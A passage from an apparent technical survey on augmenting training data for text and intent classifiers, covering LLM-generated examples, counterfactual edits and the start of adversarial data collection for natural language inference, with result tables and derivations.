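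Cost is also not a strong reason to choose word insertion over a language model. Producing 15 versions of each of 100 examples per label cost about $5 with a language model, roughly 16 times the $0.30 it cost with word insertion. But few companies would give up any accuracy to save $4.70, and an engineer's time checking labels will usually cost more than either method.

### One style as a spurious cue

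A new product may have no real requests to paraphrase. In *The Significance of Style Diversity in Annotation-Free Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbasiantaeb, Belligoli and colleagues (2026) therefore had GPT-4.1-mini write whole dialogues from only the definitions of the intents. They tested two classifiers, Llama-3.2-1B and DistilRoBERTa (a smaller version of RoBERTa), on SGD, a public set of dialogues about many services, and on a company's real trip-planning conversations. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

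| Test set and classifier | Human training data | Generated training data | Share of human-data accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Llama | 84.3 | 76.5 | 90.7% |
| Company, DistilRoBERTa | 85.1 | 73.5 | 86.3% |
| SGD, Llama | 87.5 | 81.7 | 93.3% |
| SGD, DistilRoBERTa | 92.8 | 83.2 | 89.6% |

Training DistilRoBERTa on generated instead of human data more than doubled its error rate on SGD, from 7.2% to 16.8%. The generated data did help with rare intents. For Llama on the company's data, macro-F1 rose from 0.73 with human data to 0.79 with generated data, because the human training set had fewer than 35 examples for each of four intents.

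Generated requests can also introduce a spurious cue that human data lack. Suppose the airline has human-written requests for all its old intents but only generated requests for a new one, buying an extra bag. If the generated requests are all polite, complete sentences, the classifier can learn to recognise the new intent by their politeness. It may then assign a customer's "2nd bag how much" to one of the old intents.

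Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested this by keeping generated data for two intents and replacing the data for all the others with the same amount of human data. Average F1 on those two intents fell from 0.84 to 0.38. When every intent had generated data, the style was the same for all of them, so it gave no clue to the label. Developers should therefore be careful when they add a single new intent with generated data to an existing assistant. Generating requests for the old intents too is a sensible precaution, though Abbasiantaeb and colleagues did not test it.

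Researchers tried to vary the style of the generated requests by including a description of the user in the prompt. One user might write formally, another in short keywords, and others in commands, slang or an aggressive tone. They also tried rewriting the finished requests with a model trained to imitate human users. This usually worked less well, and one version changed the intent in about 7% of cases, according to the language model that checked the labels. Training the rewriter also required real conversations, which the developer of a new product does not have.

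### Diversity or volume

Repeating one prompt is an inefficient way to increase coverage. Let p_i be the probability that the prompt produces phrasing i. The expected number of different phrasings among n generated requests is

Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Suppose customers use 100 phrasings, but the model produces ten of them 99% of the time, in equal shares, and the other 90 only 1% of the time. A hundred generated requests then contain about 11 phrasings, and a thousand contain about 19. Generating more requests won't add slang if the model never writes it.

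Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026), in *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples as they needed, largely because they removed near-duplicates. They studied sentiment, emotion and grammatical labelling, not intents. For each training example, they recorded the probability that the model gave to the correct label at each stage of training. The average of these probabilities,

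γ = (1/T) · Σ_t p_t(y | x)

is high for examples that the model learns early and keeps. Generated examples for sentiment and emotion were mostly easier to learn than human ones. Four kinds of prompt, from bare instructions to ones with examples of varying difficulty, made no consistent difference to how easily the model learned the examples.

They also trained RoBERTa on full datasets and on random thirds of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a five-level sentiment task. The generated data imitated the film reviews in SST-5, and Yelp provides the test under distribution shift.

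| Source of training data | SST-5, all data | SST-5, one third | Yelp, all data | Yelp, one third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 58.1 | 54.2 | 57.1 | 56.6 |
| Llama | 40.7 | 37.0 | 38.9 | 38.6 |
| Qwen | 40.4 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Gemma | 38.3 | 38.7 | 44.1 | 46.3 |
| Olmo | 43.0 | 17.6 | 37.6 | 20.0 |

Training on a third of the human data worked better than training on any full generated set. Tripling the generated data added at most 3.7 points on SST-5 and almost nothing on Yelp, except with Olmo's data, where training on one third seems to have failed. The generated data trailed the human data by 13 to 20 points on both tests, so the problem was not specific to distribution shift. Whether a review deserves two stars or three depends on the annotators' habits, which a language model cannot infer from the label names. Intents are usually less subjective, which may be why Abbasiantaeb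 and colleagues found smaller losses.

Abbasiantaeb and colleagues tested the effect of diversity while keeping the amount of data fixed at 1,000 generated dialogues. Topic instructions varied details such as the destination or the number of travellers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Variation in the prompt | Company, Llama | Company, DistilRoBERTa | SGD, Llama | SGD, DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
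| None | 66.0 | 63.4 | 74.8 | 79.5 |
| Topics | 71.5 | 59.5 | 76.6 | 76.4 |
| Styles | 75.1 | 66.2 | 78.1 | 81.3 |
| Topics and styles | 72.2 | 67.1 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| None, but with doubtful labels removed | 68.8 | 66.1 | 76.8 | 80.8 |

Varying the style improved every result, by between 1.8 and 9.1 points. Varying the topic helped Llama but hurt DistilRoBERTa. On the travel company's data, the topic-varied dialogues scored higher than the unvaried ones on a standard diversity measure, but DistilRoBERTa performed worse after training on them. The benefit of diversity therefore depends on what is varied. Both classifiers gained more from varied style on the company's data, and its customers differ a great deal in how they write.

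For DistilRoBERTa, removing examples with doubtful labels helped almost as much as varying the style. GPT-4.1 did the filtering. Its macro-F1 on the company's test set was only 0.64, but a model with a mediocre score can still be useful as a filter if it removes more bad examples than good ones.

Volume also made a difference. With the full generated set of 3,000 dialogues for SGD, accuracy was 81.7% for Llama and 83.2% for DistilRoBERTa, about four and five points higher than with 1,000 dialogues that varied both topic and style. Filtering accounts for part of this gain, since the full set was filtered and the smaller one apparently was not. The claim that diversity rather than volume drives the benefit is therefore too strong. More data can help while the prompts keep adding variation, but a single prompt soon produces repetitive output.

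### What remains for a trained classifier

If a language model can write good examples of an intent, a developer could also use it to classify requests directly. Since September 2026, companies have also offered typed decision models for this purpose, which take a text and a question with fixed answers and return a probability for each answer without generating text.

In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) replaced the specialised models from 24 research papers with one such model, Jev. Without any training examples, Jev matched or beat the original model on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the original had been trained on the paper's own labels. On a version of CLINC150 with out-of-scope requests, Jev's macro-F1 was 86.0, compared with 95.7 for the trained model and 83.7 for a prompted language model. Rafe and Das (2026) also included an intent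 task in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*. According to *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots*, they found that a fine-tuned DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, was most accurate when labelled data were available.

Where Jev did worse, Šuppa and Kopčan most often attributed this to a labelling convention that was not clear from the label's name. The same problem limits generated training data, because a model with no information about ATIS's rules for compound labels cannot write examples that demonstrate them. Real labels help, but training a small classifier is not always the best way to use them. With 500 labelled examples, fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa closed 59% of the gap between Jev and the original methods. Jev closed 72% with better questions and calibration, and a fine-tuned Qwen model with 27 billion parameters closed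 97%.

Small classifiers can also fail when the label depends on a relation between words. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* tested how well models detect messages in which a customer plans to leave a given company. For example, "I want to switch from Swisscom to Salt" means that Swisscom loses a customer and Salt gains one. GPT-6.2 Sol reached an F1 of 0.94 and the best decision model 0.95, while two simple classifiers trained on about 250 messages reached only 0.62 and 0.65. The simple classifiers used word counts or fixed sentence vectors, so their scores are weak evidence of how a fine-tuned BERT would perform.

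Cost used to be a strong argument for small models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on sentiment and topic tasks. The small models did as well or better on three of the four datasets. They cost $5 to $33 per million requests, while the large models cost $192 to $2,702. The table compares these small models with the newer systems in the churn study, but the prices are not strictly comparable because the churn messages averaged only eight words.

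| System | Price per million requests | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT on a cloud server | $5–33 | 0.1–0.6 seconds |
| Six best typed decision models | $0–47 | 0.3–0.6 seconds |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $684 | 1.5 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $1,164 | 1.1 seconds |

Decision models now cost about as much as a small classifier on a rented server, so price alone no longer justifies training a classifier. Rodrigues and Vas found that a classifier on the developer's own hardware still answers within a few milliseconds. Running it there also means that customers' messages need not leave the company. Small open language models can run locally too, but the best of the 41 that Ganesh and colleagues tested averaged only 66.0% accuracy without task-specific training.

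When labels are scarce, classifying requests directly with a large language model works better than training a smaller classifier on generated ones. With five real and ten generated requests per intent, the best BERT classifier in Castillo-López and colleagues' study reached a macro-F1 of 85.5 on CLINC150. Claude Haiku 4.5, given no examples, reached 88.8 in Rodrigues and Vas's test, which also included out-of-scope requests. A stronger generator might close this gap. For now, generated data are most useful to developers who need a fast or private classifier and have only a few real examples to train it on.

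## Minimal edits that change the label

Typos, paraphrases and generated requests expose a classifier to more ways of expressing an intent. Counterfactual edits, such as replacing "cancel" with "change" in a request about a flight, are instead meant to stop the classifier from relying on spurious cues. They should work even for cues that nobody has noticed, because the annotator only needs to know what makes a label correct.

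Nearly all the evidence comes from film reviews and natural language inference. Early results were encouraging, but the advantage of edited examples often shrank or disappeared when researchers compared them with the same amount of ordinary data.

### Reviews and sentence pairs edited by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowdworkers to turn positive IMDb film reviews into negative ones and vice versa. Workers had to keep each review coherent and change only what was necessary. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a scene in a sports film and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Each edit took about five minutes and paid $0.65.

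Genre is one of the cues that such edits make uninformative. In the original reviews, "horror" is associated with negative opinions and "romantic" with positive ones. An editor who makes a negative horror review positive leaves the word "horror" in place, so it occurs about equally often with both labels in the combined data.

The table gives accuracy in per cent for a linear classifier based on word counts and for BERT.

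| Training reviews | Word counts, original test | Word counts, edited test | BERT, original test | BERT, edited test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The word-count classifier trained on 1,700 original reviews did no better than guessing on edited ones. BERT did much better, probably because its pretraining included text in which the same cues do not hold. BERT trained with added edits scored 1.7 points lower on the original test and 9.0 points higher on the edited one than the size-matched control trained on 3,400 original reviews.

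The edited test set resembles the added training data, so text from other sources makes a more informative test. BERT trained with the edits scored 85.1% on Amazon products, 82.9% on Twitter posts and 89.4% on Yelp. These scores are 3.6 to 5.1 points higher than those of the size-matched control, which scored 80.0%, 79.3% and 85.3%.

BERT could also distinguish edited reviews from originals 77% of the time, so the editors left traces of their style. But both labels are equally common among the edits, so this style doesn't help predict the label.

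For natural language inference, workers edited the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to fit each of the other two labels. This expanded about 1,700 original pairs to 8,300. Some of the new pairs keep the same hypothesis but have a different label, so a model cannot classify them from the hypothesis alone. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 unedited pairs and 44.0% after training on the edited set. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

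BERT scored 67.1% on edited pairs after training on the edited set, compared with 55.4% after training on the same number of ordinary pairs. On ordinary SNLI pairs, the model trained on the edited set scored 73.5%, while the one trained on ordinary pairs scored 77.8%. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did not test these models on inference data from another source, so the gain might be limited to pairs that other crowdworkers had edited in the same way.

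### Noise on edited and unedited words

A follow-up, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a small regression model to explain why classifiers pick up spurious cues at all. A background factor z influences two features, but only the first determines the label:

x_1 = b·z + noise, x_2 = c·z + noise, y = k·x_1 + noise

If the regression sees x_1 exactly, it gives x_2 no weight. If it sees x_1 only with measurement error of variance σ_ε², the weight on x_2 becomes

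β_2 = k·b·c·σ_z²·σ_ε² / D

where σ_z² is the variance of z and D is a positive number that depends on all the variances. The second feature now helps because it contains information about z, and so about the part of x_1 that the error hides. A network trained on limited data represents meaning imperfectly, which Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues argue has a similar effect to measurement error.

If editors change the words that determine the label, replacing those words with random ones during training should lower accuracy the most on new kinds of text. The table gives the approximate change in accuracy, in percentage points, when all the words in one group were replaced.

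| Words replaced in training | Word counts, IMDb | Word counts, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the editors changed | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| Those the editors left alone | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

As predicted, noise on the edited words lowered performance on Yelp far more than noise on the unedited words. Noise on the unedited words slightly improved the word-count classifier, but it lowered BERT's score on Yelp by 13.6 points. Random words make text unnatural, which may explain part of this loss. The rest suggests that the unedited words contain information that remains useful in other kinds of review, and that a model will lose this information if it learns to ignore them.

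Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues also tried replacing the human editors with four automatic methods, published between 2017 and 2020, for reversing a review's sentiment. On Amazon reviews, BERT scored 80.0% when trained on ordinary reviews alone, 83.3% with human edits and between 61.8% and 78.4% with automatic edits.

### The same number of ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing test of natural language inference under distribution shift. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, trained it separately on each of five samples of 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and compared the resulting models on MNLI.

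The edited set did better on MNLI than the 1,700 original pairs alone, but adding the same number of new pairs would have helped just as much. Edits also repeat most of the text they start from, so the edited set contained about 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Training on the edits made the model less robust on one diagnostic test, which adds "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis. This introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged. The model trained with edits did worse than the one trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than the model trained on only the 1,700 originals, despite having more data.

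Cost is not a reason to prefer the method either. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work that found crowdworkers take about as long to write a new inference example as to edit an existing one. They also cite Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), who found that edited yes/no reading questions were worth collecting only when editing a question was cheaper than writing a new one.

### Complete and partial edits in a linear model

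Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. Their model has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and features whose averages depend on it:

x_r = y·μ_r + noise, x_s = y·μ_s + noise

The robust features x_r keep this relation to the label everywhere, while the spurious features x_s have it only in the training data. All the noise is independent and has variance 1.

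Write x for all the features together and μ for their combined mean vector. Least-squares regression finds the weights w that solve

E[x·xᵀ]·w = E[x·y]

Here E[x·xᵀ] = I + μ·μᵀ and E[x·y] = μ, which gives w = μ / (1 + ‖μ‖²). Robust and spurious features receive weight by the same rule, because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

A complete edit moves every robust feature to the average of the other class by subtracting 2y·μ_r. It leaves x_s alone and reverses the label. In the edited example, x_s still has the average y·μ_s but the label is now −y. Across equal numbers of original and edited examples, the relation between the spurious features and the label cancels:

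E[x_s · label] = ½·μ_s − ½·μ_s = 0

The correlation between robust and spurious features cancels in the same way, because the edit reverses the average of the robust features but not that of the spurious ones. The equations for the two groups then separate. The robust features get weights μ_r / (1 + ‖μ_r‖²), the same as in a regression on those features alone, and the spurious features get zero.

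Suppose the robust features consist of x_r1, which editors change, and x_r2, which they don't. Then x_r2 has the same average under both labels, so its correlation with the label cancels, as it did for x_s. Regression gives x_r2 zero weight even though it is a good feature. The weights become μ_r1 / (1 + ‖μ_r1‖²) on x_r1 and zero on everything else.

This could easily happen with requests. An annotator turns "My meeting is off, so please cancel my flight" into "My meeting is off, so please change my flight". The first clause now appears under both intents, and a classifier trained on enough such pairs will ignore it. When a customer writes "My meeting is off, I won't need the Denver flight", the classifier will then miss one of the best clues that the customer wants to cancel.

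Joshi and He measure the damage on shifted data in which x_s is pure noise. Their error is the average squared difference between a model's output and that of the robust solution. Let μ_r and μ_s both have length 1, and let a = ‖μ_r1‖² be the share of the robust signal that the edits touch. Without augmentation, the weights are μ/3, while the robust solution is μ_r/2. The error is

(1/2 − 1/3)² · 2 + (1/3)² = 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6

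where 2 is the average square of μ_r·x_r. With partial edits, the error is

1/2 − 2a/(1 + a) + a/(1 + a) = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

The first term comes from the robust solution's output, the last from the partially edited model's output, and the middle one from their product. If edits change a quarter of the robust signal, the error is 0.30, nearly twice the error without augmentation. The errors with and without augmentation are equal at a = 0.5.

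Joshi and He give a different threshold, 0.767, because their appendix leaves out the correlation between the edited and unedited robust features, which exists because both depend on the label. This omission makes the middle term equal to a instead of 2a/(1 + a). Their qualitative conclusion still holds, but edits need to cover only half of the robust signal, rather than three quarters, to break even.

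Classification accuracy gives the same threshold. If the sign of each model's output decides the label and the cue is noise, the ordinary model is right with probability Φ(1/√2) and the partially edited one with probability Φ(√a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two probabilities are equal at a = 0.5. The same calculation also covers cases where the cue does not become noise.

| Training data | Cue works as in training | Cue is noise | Cue is reversed |
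|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.25 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| Partial edits, a = 0.75 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Complete edits | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Training on edited examples lowers accuracy while the cue still predicts the label, which is consistent with the losses on original reviews and ordinary SNLI pairs. When the cue reverses, training on even poor edits gives higher accuracy than training on ordinary data. Whether partial edits help therefore depends on both how much the editors change and how badly the cue fails in use.

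The model may also explain why edits helped more with reviews than with inference. A long review usually expresses its verdict several times, so an editor has to change many words to reverse it. In inference, a single change to a pair of short sentences is often enough to reverse the label, which leaves the other parts that could have determined it unchanged.

### Edits of one kind, tests of another

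Real text has no clear list of robust features, so Joshi and He sorted the human edits by type. Some edits insert words, some replace single words, and others change a number, a negation or a whole phrase. Each training set had 700 original SNLI pairs and 700 edited pairs of one type, and the control had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Word replacement | Insertion | Phrase replacement | Number | Negation | Deletion |
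|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replacements | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

A model trained on insertions scored 79.3% on insertions but 55.0% on negation, 14 points below a model trained on ordinary data. Training on phrase replacement transferred best to the other types of edit, probably because it is a broad category that overlaps with them.

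The negation test has only 80 examples, so that gap amounts to about 11 examples. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five other samples of the training data. Insertions again did worse than ordinary data on negation, by 9 points, but word replacements now did slightly better than ordinary data on most tests. The evidence that insertions transfer poorly is therefore fairly good, but the harm from word replacements may have been due to chance in the sampling.

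The harm also depends on what share of the training pairs are edits. When 700 of the 7,000 pairs were edits, training with insertions and training on ordinary data both gave 77.3% on negation. The ordinary pairs evidently kept the other features useful.

Training on one type of edit helped more with other types when the task was yes/no reading questions. Joshi and He replaced 683 of about 9,400 training questions with edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. Word replacements raised accuracy on all five kinds of edited test, including from 61.0% to 70.8% on changed numbers. Edits to negations raised accuracy on negation from 62.6% to 72.9% but lowered it slightly on replaced words and phrases.

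Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 pairs and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types of edit. With all the types included, training on edited pairs gave higher accuracy than training on the same number of ordinary SNLI pairs. This advantage lasted only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, ordinary pairs kept adding new variation, while edited pairs mostly repeated familiar changes. This fits the result of Huang and colleagues, who used 8,300 examples.

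The edits also helped a stronger pretrained model less. In a separate comparison on MNLI, BERT rose from 59.7% to 60.2% with the edits, which is within the variation between runs, while RoBERTa fell from 73.8% to 70.0%.

### New cues from the editors' habits

SNLI's writers often negated a sentence to contradict it, so negation became one of the best-known spurious cues in the dataset. The edits were intended to remove such cues, but Joshi and He found that negation predicted "contradiction" even more strongly in the edited data.

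They checked the effect on two test sets with misleading negation. The first adds the phrase about false and true, as in Huang and colleagues' test. The second consists of naturally written MNLI pairs with a negated hypothesis that does not contradict the premise. Accuracy on the first set was 57.5% after training on ordinary pairs and 49.6% after training with edits. On the second set, it fell from 63.3% to 55.7%. The second result matters more, because nobody would write the phrase used in the first set.

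The edits also strengthened word overlap as a cue for entailment. In SNLI, pairs in which more than 90% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise are usually entailments, and in the edited data they are entailments even more often. Perhaps editors who needed an entailment found it easiest to reuse the premise's words. With either kind of training, models scored below 10% on the HANS pairs where this cue gives the wrong answer, so these scores don't establish which training was worse.

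Intent data could develop the same problem. Annotators who turn cancellations into other requests might often write "don't cancel", as in "don't cancel my flight, just move it". A model trained on these edits would then associate negation with "change a booking" and mislabel "I don't want this flight any more". Developers can check for this by counting how often each common word occurs with each intent before and after editing.

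### More varied edits

If partial edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022), in *CORE*, used a language model to widen the range of edits. Their method has three steps:

1. A search model, trained on human edits, looks through millions of sentences for ones that resemble the original but have the opposite label.
2. A program extracts the main words from those sentences.
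3. GPT-3 receives the original and the extracted words, and edits the original to reverse its label.

The extracted words lead GPT-3 to make changes it doesn't usually make. For natural language inference, the edits contained 1,400 changes of negation without the search step and 691 with it.

Dixit and colleagues added about 1,700 edits to the full IMDb training set, increasing its size by 7%, and trained DeBERTa on the result. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

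| Added examples | IMDb | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Human-edited IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 91.2 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| Human edits | 91.3 | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 88.5 |
| GPT-3 edits without search | 91.1 | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 86.2 |
| CORE edits | 91.2 | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 86.4 |

CORE beat human edits on all three shifted datasets, but human edits remained best on the human-edited test. The result for the size-matched control is hard to believe, because adding 1,700 genuine film reviews to more than 20,000 should not lower the score by 11 points on SST-2, which also consists of film reviews. The comparison with no added data is safer, and CORE gained between 2.0 and 6.2 points in it.

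For natural language inference, Dixit and colleagues added 9,500 edited examples to the MNLI training data. Accuracy on HANS rose from 68.2% to 72.6% with CORE's edits, but fell to 64.4% with GPT-3 edits made without the search step. On the ordinary MNLI test, all three models scored within half a point of each other. So edits by the same language model raised or lowered accuracy on HANS depending on how varied they were, as Joshi and He would predict.

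The researchers checked a sample of CORE's edits by hand and found that about 40% had the wrong label. The edits could still help because they were a small part of the training data. They increased the number of reviews by 7%, so wrong labels made up less than 3% of the whole set. A developer with only a few hundred real requests would need more edits relative to the real data, and could not tolerate such a high error rate.

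Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, dropped the requirement that edits be minimal. They fine-tuned one GPT-2 model on positive reviews and another on negative ones. To reverse a review's sentiment, they had the model trained on the opposite sentiment write a new sentence containing the original's main topics. For example, a sentence about a game the writer "can't wait to buy" for another console became one about a game the writer "can't recommend".

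They trained RoBERTa with 30 random seeds per method and kept every training set at 8,173 sentences, 2,203 of them edits, which makes this one of the more careful comparisons. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Edits | IMDb | Human-edited IMDb | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 92.1 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Antonym substitution | 92.7 | 94.2 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
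| Looser rewriting by GPT-2 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Human edits | 93.1 | 96.1 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

Looser rewriting beat antonym substitution on every test, but it improved on ordinary data by at most 1.5 points on the three shifted datasets. Human edits gained 2.4 points on Twitter and lost 0.2 on Yelp. So with RoBERTa and equal amounts of data, edits helped somewhat with sentiment, though less than they had helped BERT in 2019.

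Similarity to the original still mattered. When Howard and colleagues had GPT-2 write new reviews of the opposite sentiment without requiring it to keep the original topics, accuracy fell on every test except IMDb itself. Raising the number of edits from about 4,700 to 7,500 continued to improve accuracy on edited film reviews but not on Amazon reviews. In a sample of 50 rewritten sentences, only about half had changed sentiment.

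The share of edits had a similar effect in *CREST* (2023), which generates edits by replacing the words that a classifier relies on. Adding checked edits equal to 4% of the IMDb training data improved accuracy on every shifted dataset, and by more than human edits did. When the edits equalled 85% of the training data, accuracy on those datasets had begun to fall.

### Changing the cue and keeping the label

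A developer who already knows the spurious cue can edit it directly. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, studied cases where an attribute, such as the author of a clinical note, is correlated with the label in the training data. Doctors who specialise in a disease write most of the notes about it, so their writing style predicts the diagnosis. The remedy is to produce each note as every doctor would have written it and to keep the diagnosis. With N notes and K authors, training minimises

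(1 / NK) · Σ_i Σ_c loss(h(x_i(c)), y_i)

where h is the classifier, y_i is the diagnosis and x_i(c) is note i in the style of author c. Every style now appears equally often with every diagnosis. Unlike the edits described so far, these are label-preserving.

The alternative is to reweight the existing examples by P(y)·P(c) / P(y, c). In the airline's storm data, 900 requests that mention Denver are cancellations and 100 are searches. If another 1,000 requests without Denver show the reverse pattern, each Denver search gets a weight of 5 and each Denver cancellation a weight of 0.56. This removes the correlation, but 100 examples now carry half the total weight of the Denver requests. Replacing the cities in existing searches with Denver would supply hundreds more Denver searches.

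Changing the writing style of a text is harder than replacing the name of a city. A language model that imitates a doctor who always records blood pressure might invent a reading for a patient who never had one taken. Feder and colleagues therefore used other records to find pairs of patients who had similar medication and laboratory results and the same first doctor, but different doctors at discharge. They measured how the representation changed between one patient's early note and discharge summary, then applied the same change to the other patient's early note. This assumes that the two patients' notes would have changed in the same way under the same doctor.

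This raised precision by more than 7 points and recall by more than 8 when models diagnosed conditions from notes at other hospitals. It also beat reweighting and three training methods designed to make the model ignore patterns specific to a hospital. Simply asking a language model for more notes helped less than any of these.

A second experiment used restaurant reviews, sampled so that mentions of food correlated with the rating. A language model rewrote each review to say either more or less about food, guided by reviews with similar ratings. The table gives a simple classifier's accuracy in per cent.

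| Method | Ordinary reviews | Reviews with the artificial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 85 | 64 |
| Reweighting | 84 | 68 |
| Generated reviews without guidance | 80 | 62 |
| Rewriting guided by matched reviews | 84 | 75 |

Guided rewriting recovered about half of the loss. Unguided generation made results worse on both tests, so the benefit came from knowing what to change. The main limitation is that the developer has to identify the cue, record it for every training example and have enough other information to find fair matches. In simulations, Feder and colleagues found that rewriting usually beat reweighting even when the rewrites were fairly inaccurate, but not when they were very inaccurate.

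When an intent classifier's spurious cue is a city, Louvan and Magnini's exchange of slot values is already the right edit. It would not help with a cue outside the slots, such as the style of the people who wrote the requests.

### Edits by recent language models

Newer language models write more fluent edits than GPT-2 or GPT-3, but labelling the edits correctly is still a problem. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B edited sentence pairs for inference and sentences for topic classification in six languages. Each model identified the words that mattered most and replaced them. The researchers then added the edits to the training data of a multilingual BERT. The table gives its accuracy on inference in per cent.

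| Original training data | Test language | No edits | Qwen edits | Gemma edits | Llama edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | English | 68.7 | 69.9 | 71.7 | 70.9 |
| English only | Spanish | 66.1 | 65.4 | 64.4 | 63.5 |
| English only | Hindi | 56.1 | 55.3 | 52.4 | 51.3 |
| All six languages | English | 72.2 | 73.5 | 74.6 | 74.6 |
| All six languages | Swahili | 59.0 | 57.7 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

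English accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points in both settings. With English originals, accuracy fell in nearly every other language, and in most of them it fell furthest with edits from Llama, the largest of the three models. With originals in all six languages, most languages gained a little, but Swahili lost up to 3.8 points. The edits also enlarged the training set, so the English gain might be smaller against a control of the same size. Some topic results rose and others fell, and the scores suggest that the test set had only about 100 sentences, too few to detect differences of a few points.

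Many of the edits did not work as intended. Depending on the language, only 34% to 51% of those written directly in it changed BERT's prediction on inference pairs. A changed prediction does not prove that the correct label changed, because BERT may have misclassified the edited pair. Wang and colleagues also found edits that copied the original, contradicted themselves or merely added a negation, a habit that had already caused problems with crowdworkers.

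None of these experiments edited requests from one intent to another, which is harder because there are more labels. A film review's sentiment has one opposite, but a request in CLINC150 could be changed to any of 149 other intents. Most of those edits would be pointless, since turning a recipe request into a bank transfer means writing a new sentence. Edits make more sense between intents that a classifier often confuses, such as spending history and transactions. Changing a single word can then change the label, but an annotator or a second model needs to check that it does.

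## Examples written by people to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people try to write new examples that a given model gets wrong, whereas counterfactual edits stay close to an existing example. The writers earn more when they succeed, which should draw them towards the model's current weaknesses.

For the airline assistant, the process might go like this:

1. The developer gives a writer an intent, such as "cancel a booking", and access to the current classifier.
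2. The writer types "Please cancel my flight". The classifier gets it right, so the writer earns only the basic rate and tries again.
3. The writer types "Denver's off, give someone else my seat". The classifier predicts "change a booking", which earns the writer a bonus if the label holds up.
4. Other people label the request independently. If they agree that it is a cancellation, the developer adds it to the training set.
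5. The developer may retrain the classifier and start another round against the new version.

The controlled experiments on this method used natural language inference and reading comprehension.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran this process three times to build the ANLI dataset. Crowdworkers received a passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit both. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model gave each label. They had up to five attempts per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a hypothesis fooled the model, two other workers checked its label, and a third broke any tie.

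One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The writer's hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This follows from the passage, but the model classified it as neutral.

| Round | Model to fool | Source of passages | Training pairs | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average time per confirmed example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
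| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 199 seconds |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 355 seconds |
| 3 | Stronger RoBERTa models | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and instructions | 100,459 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 284 seconds |

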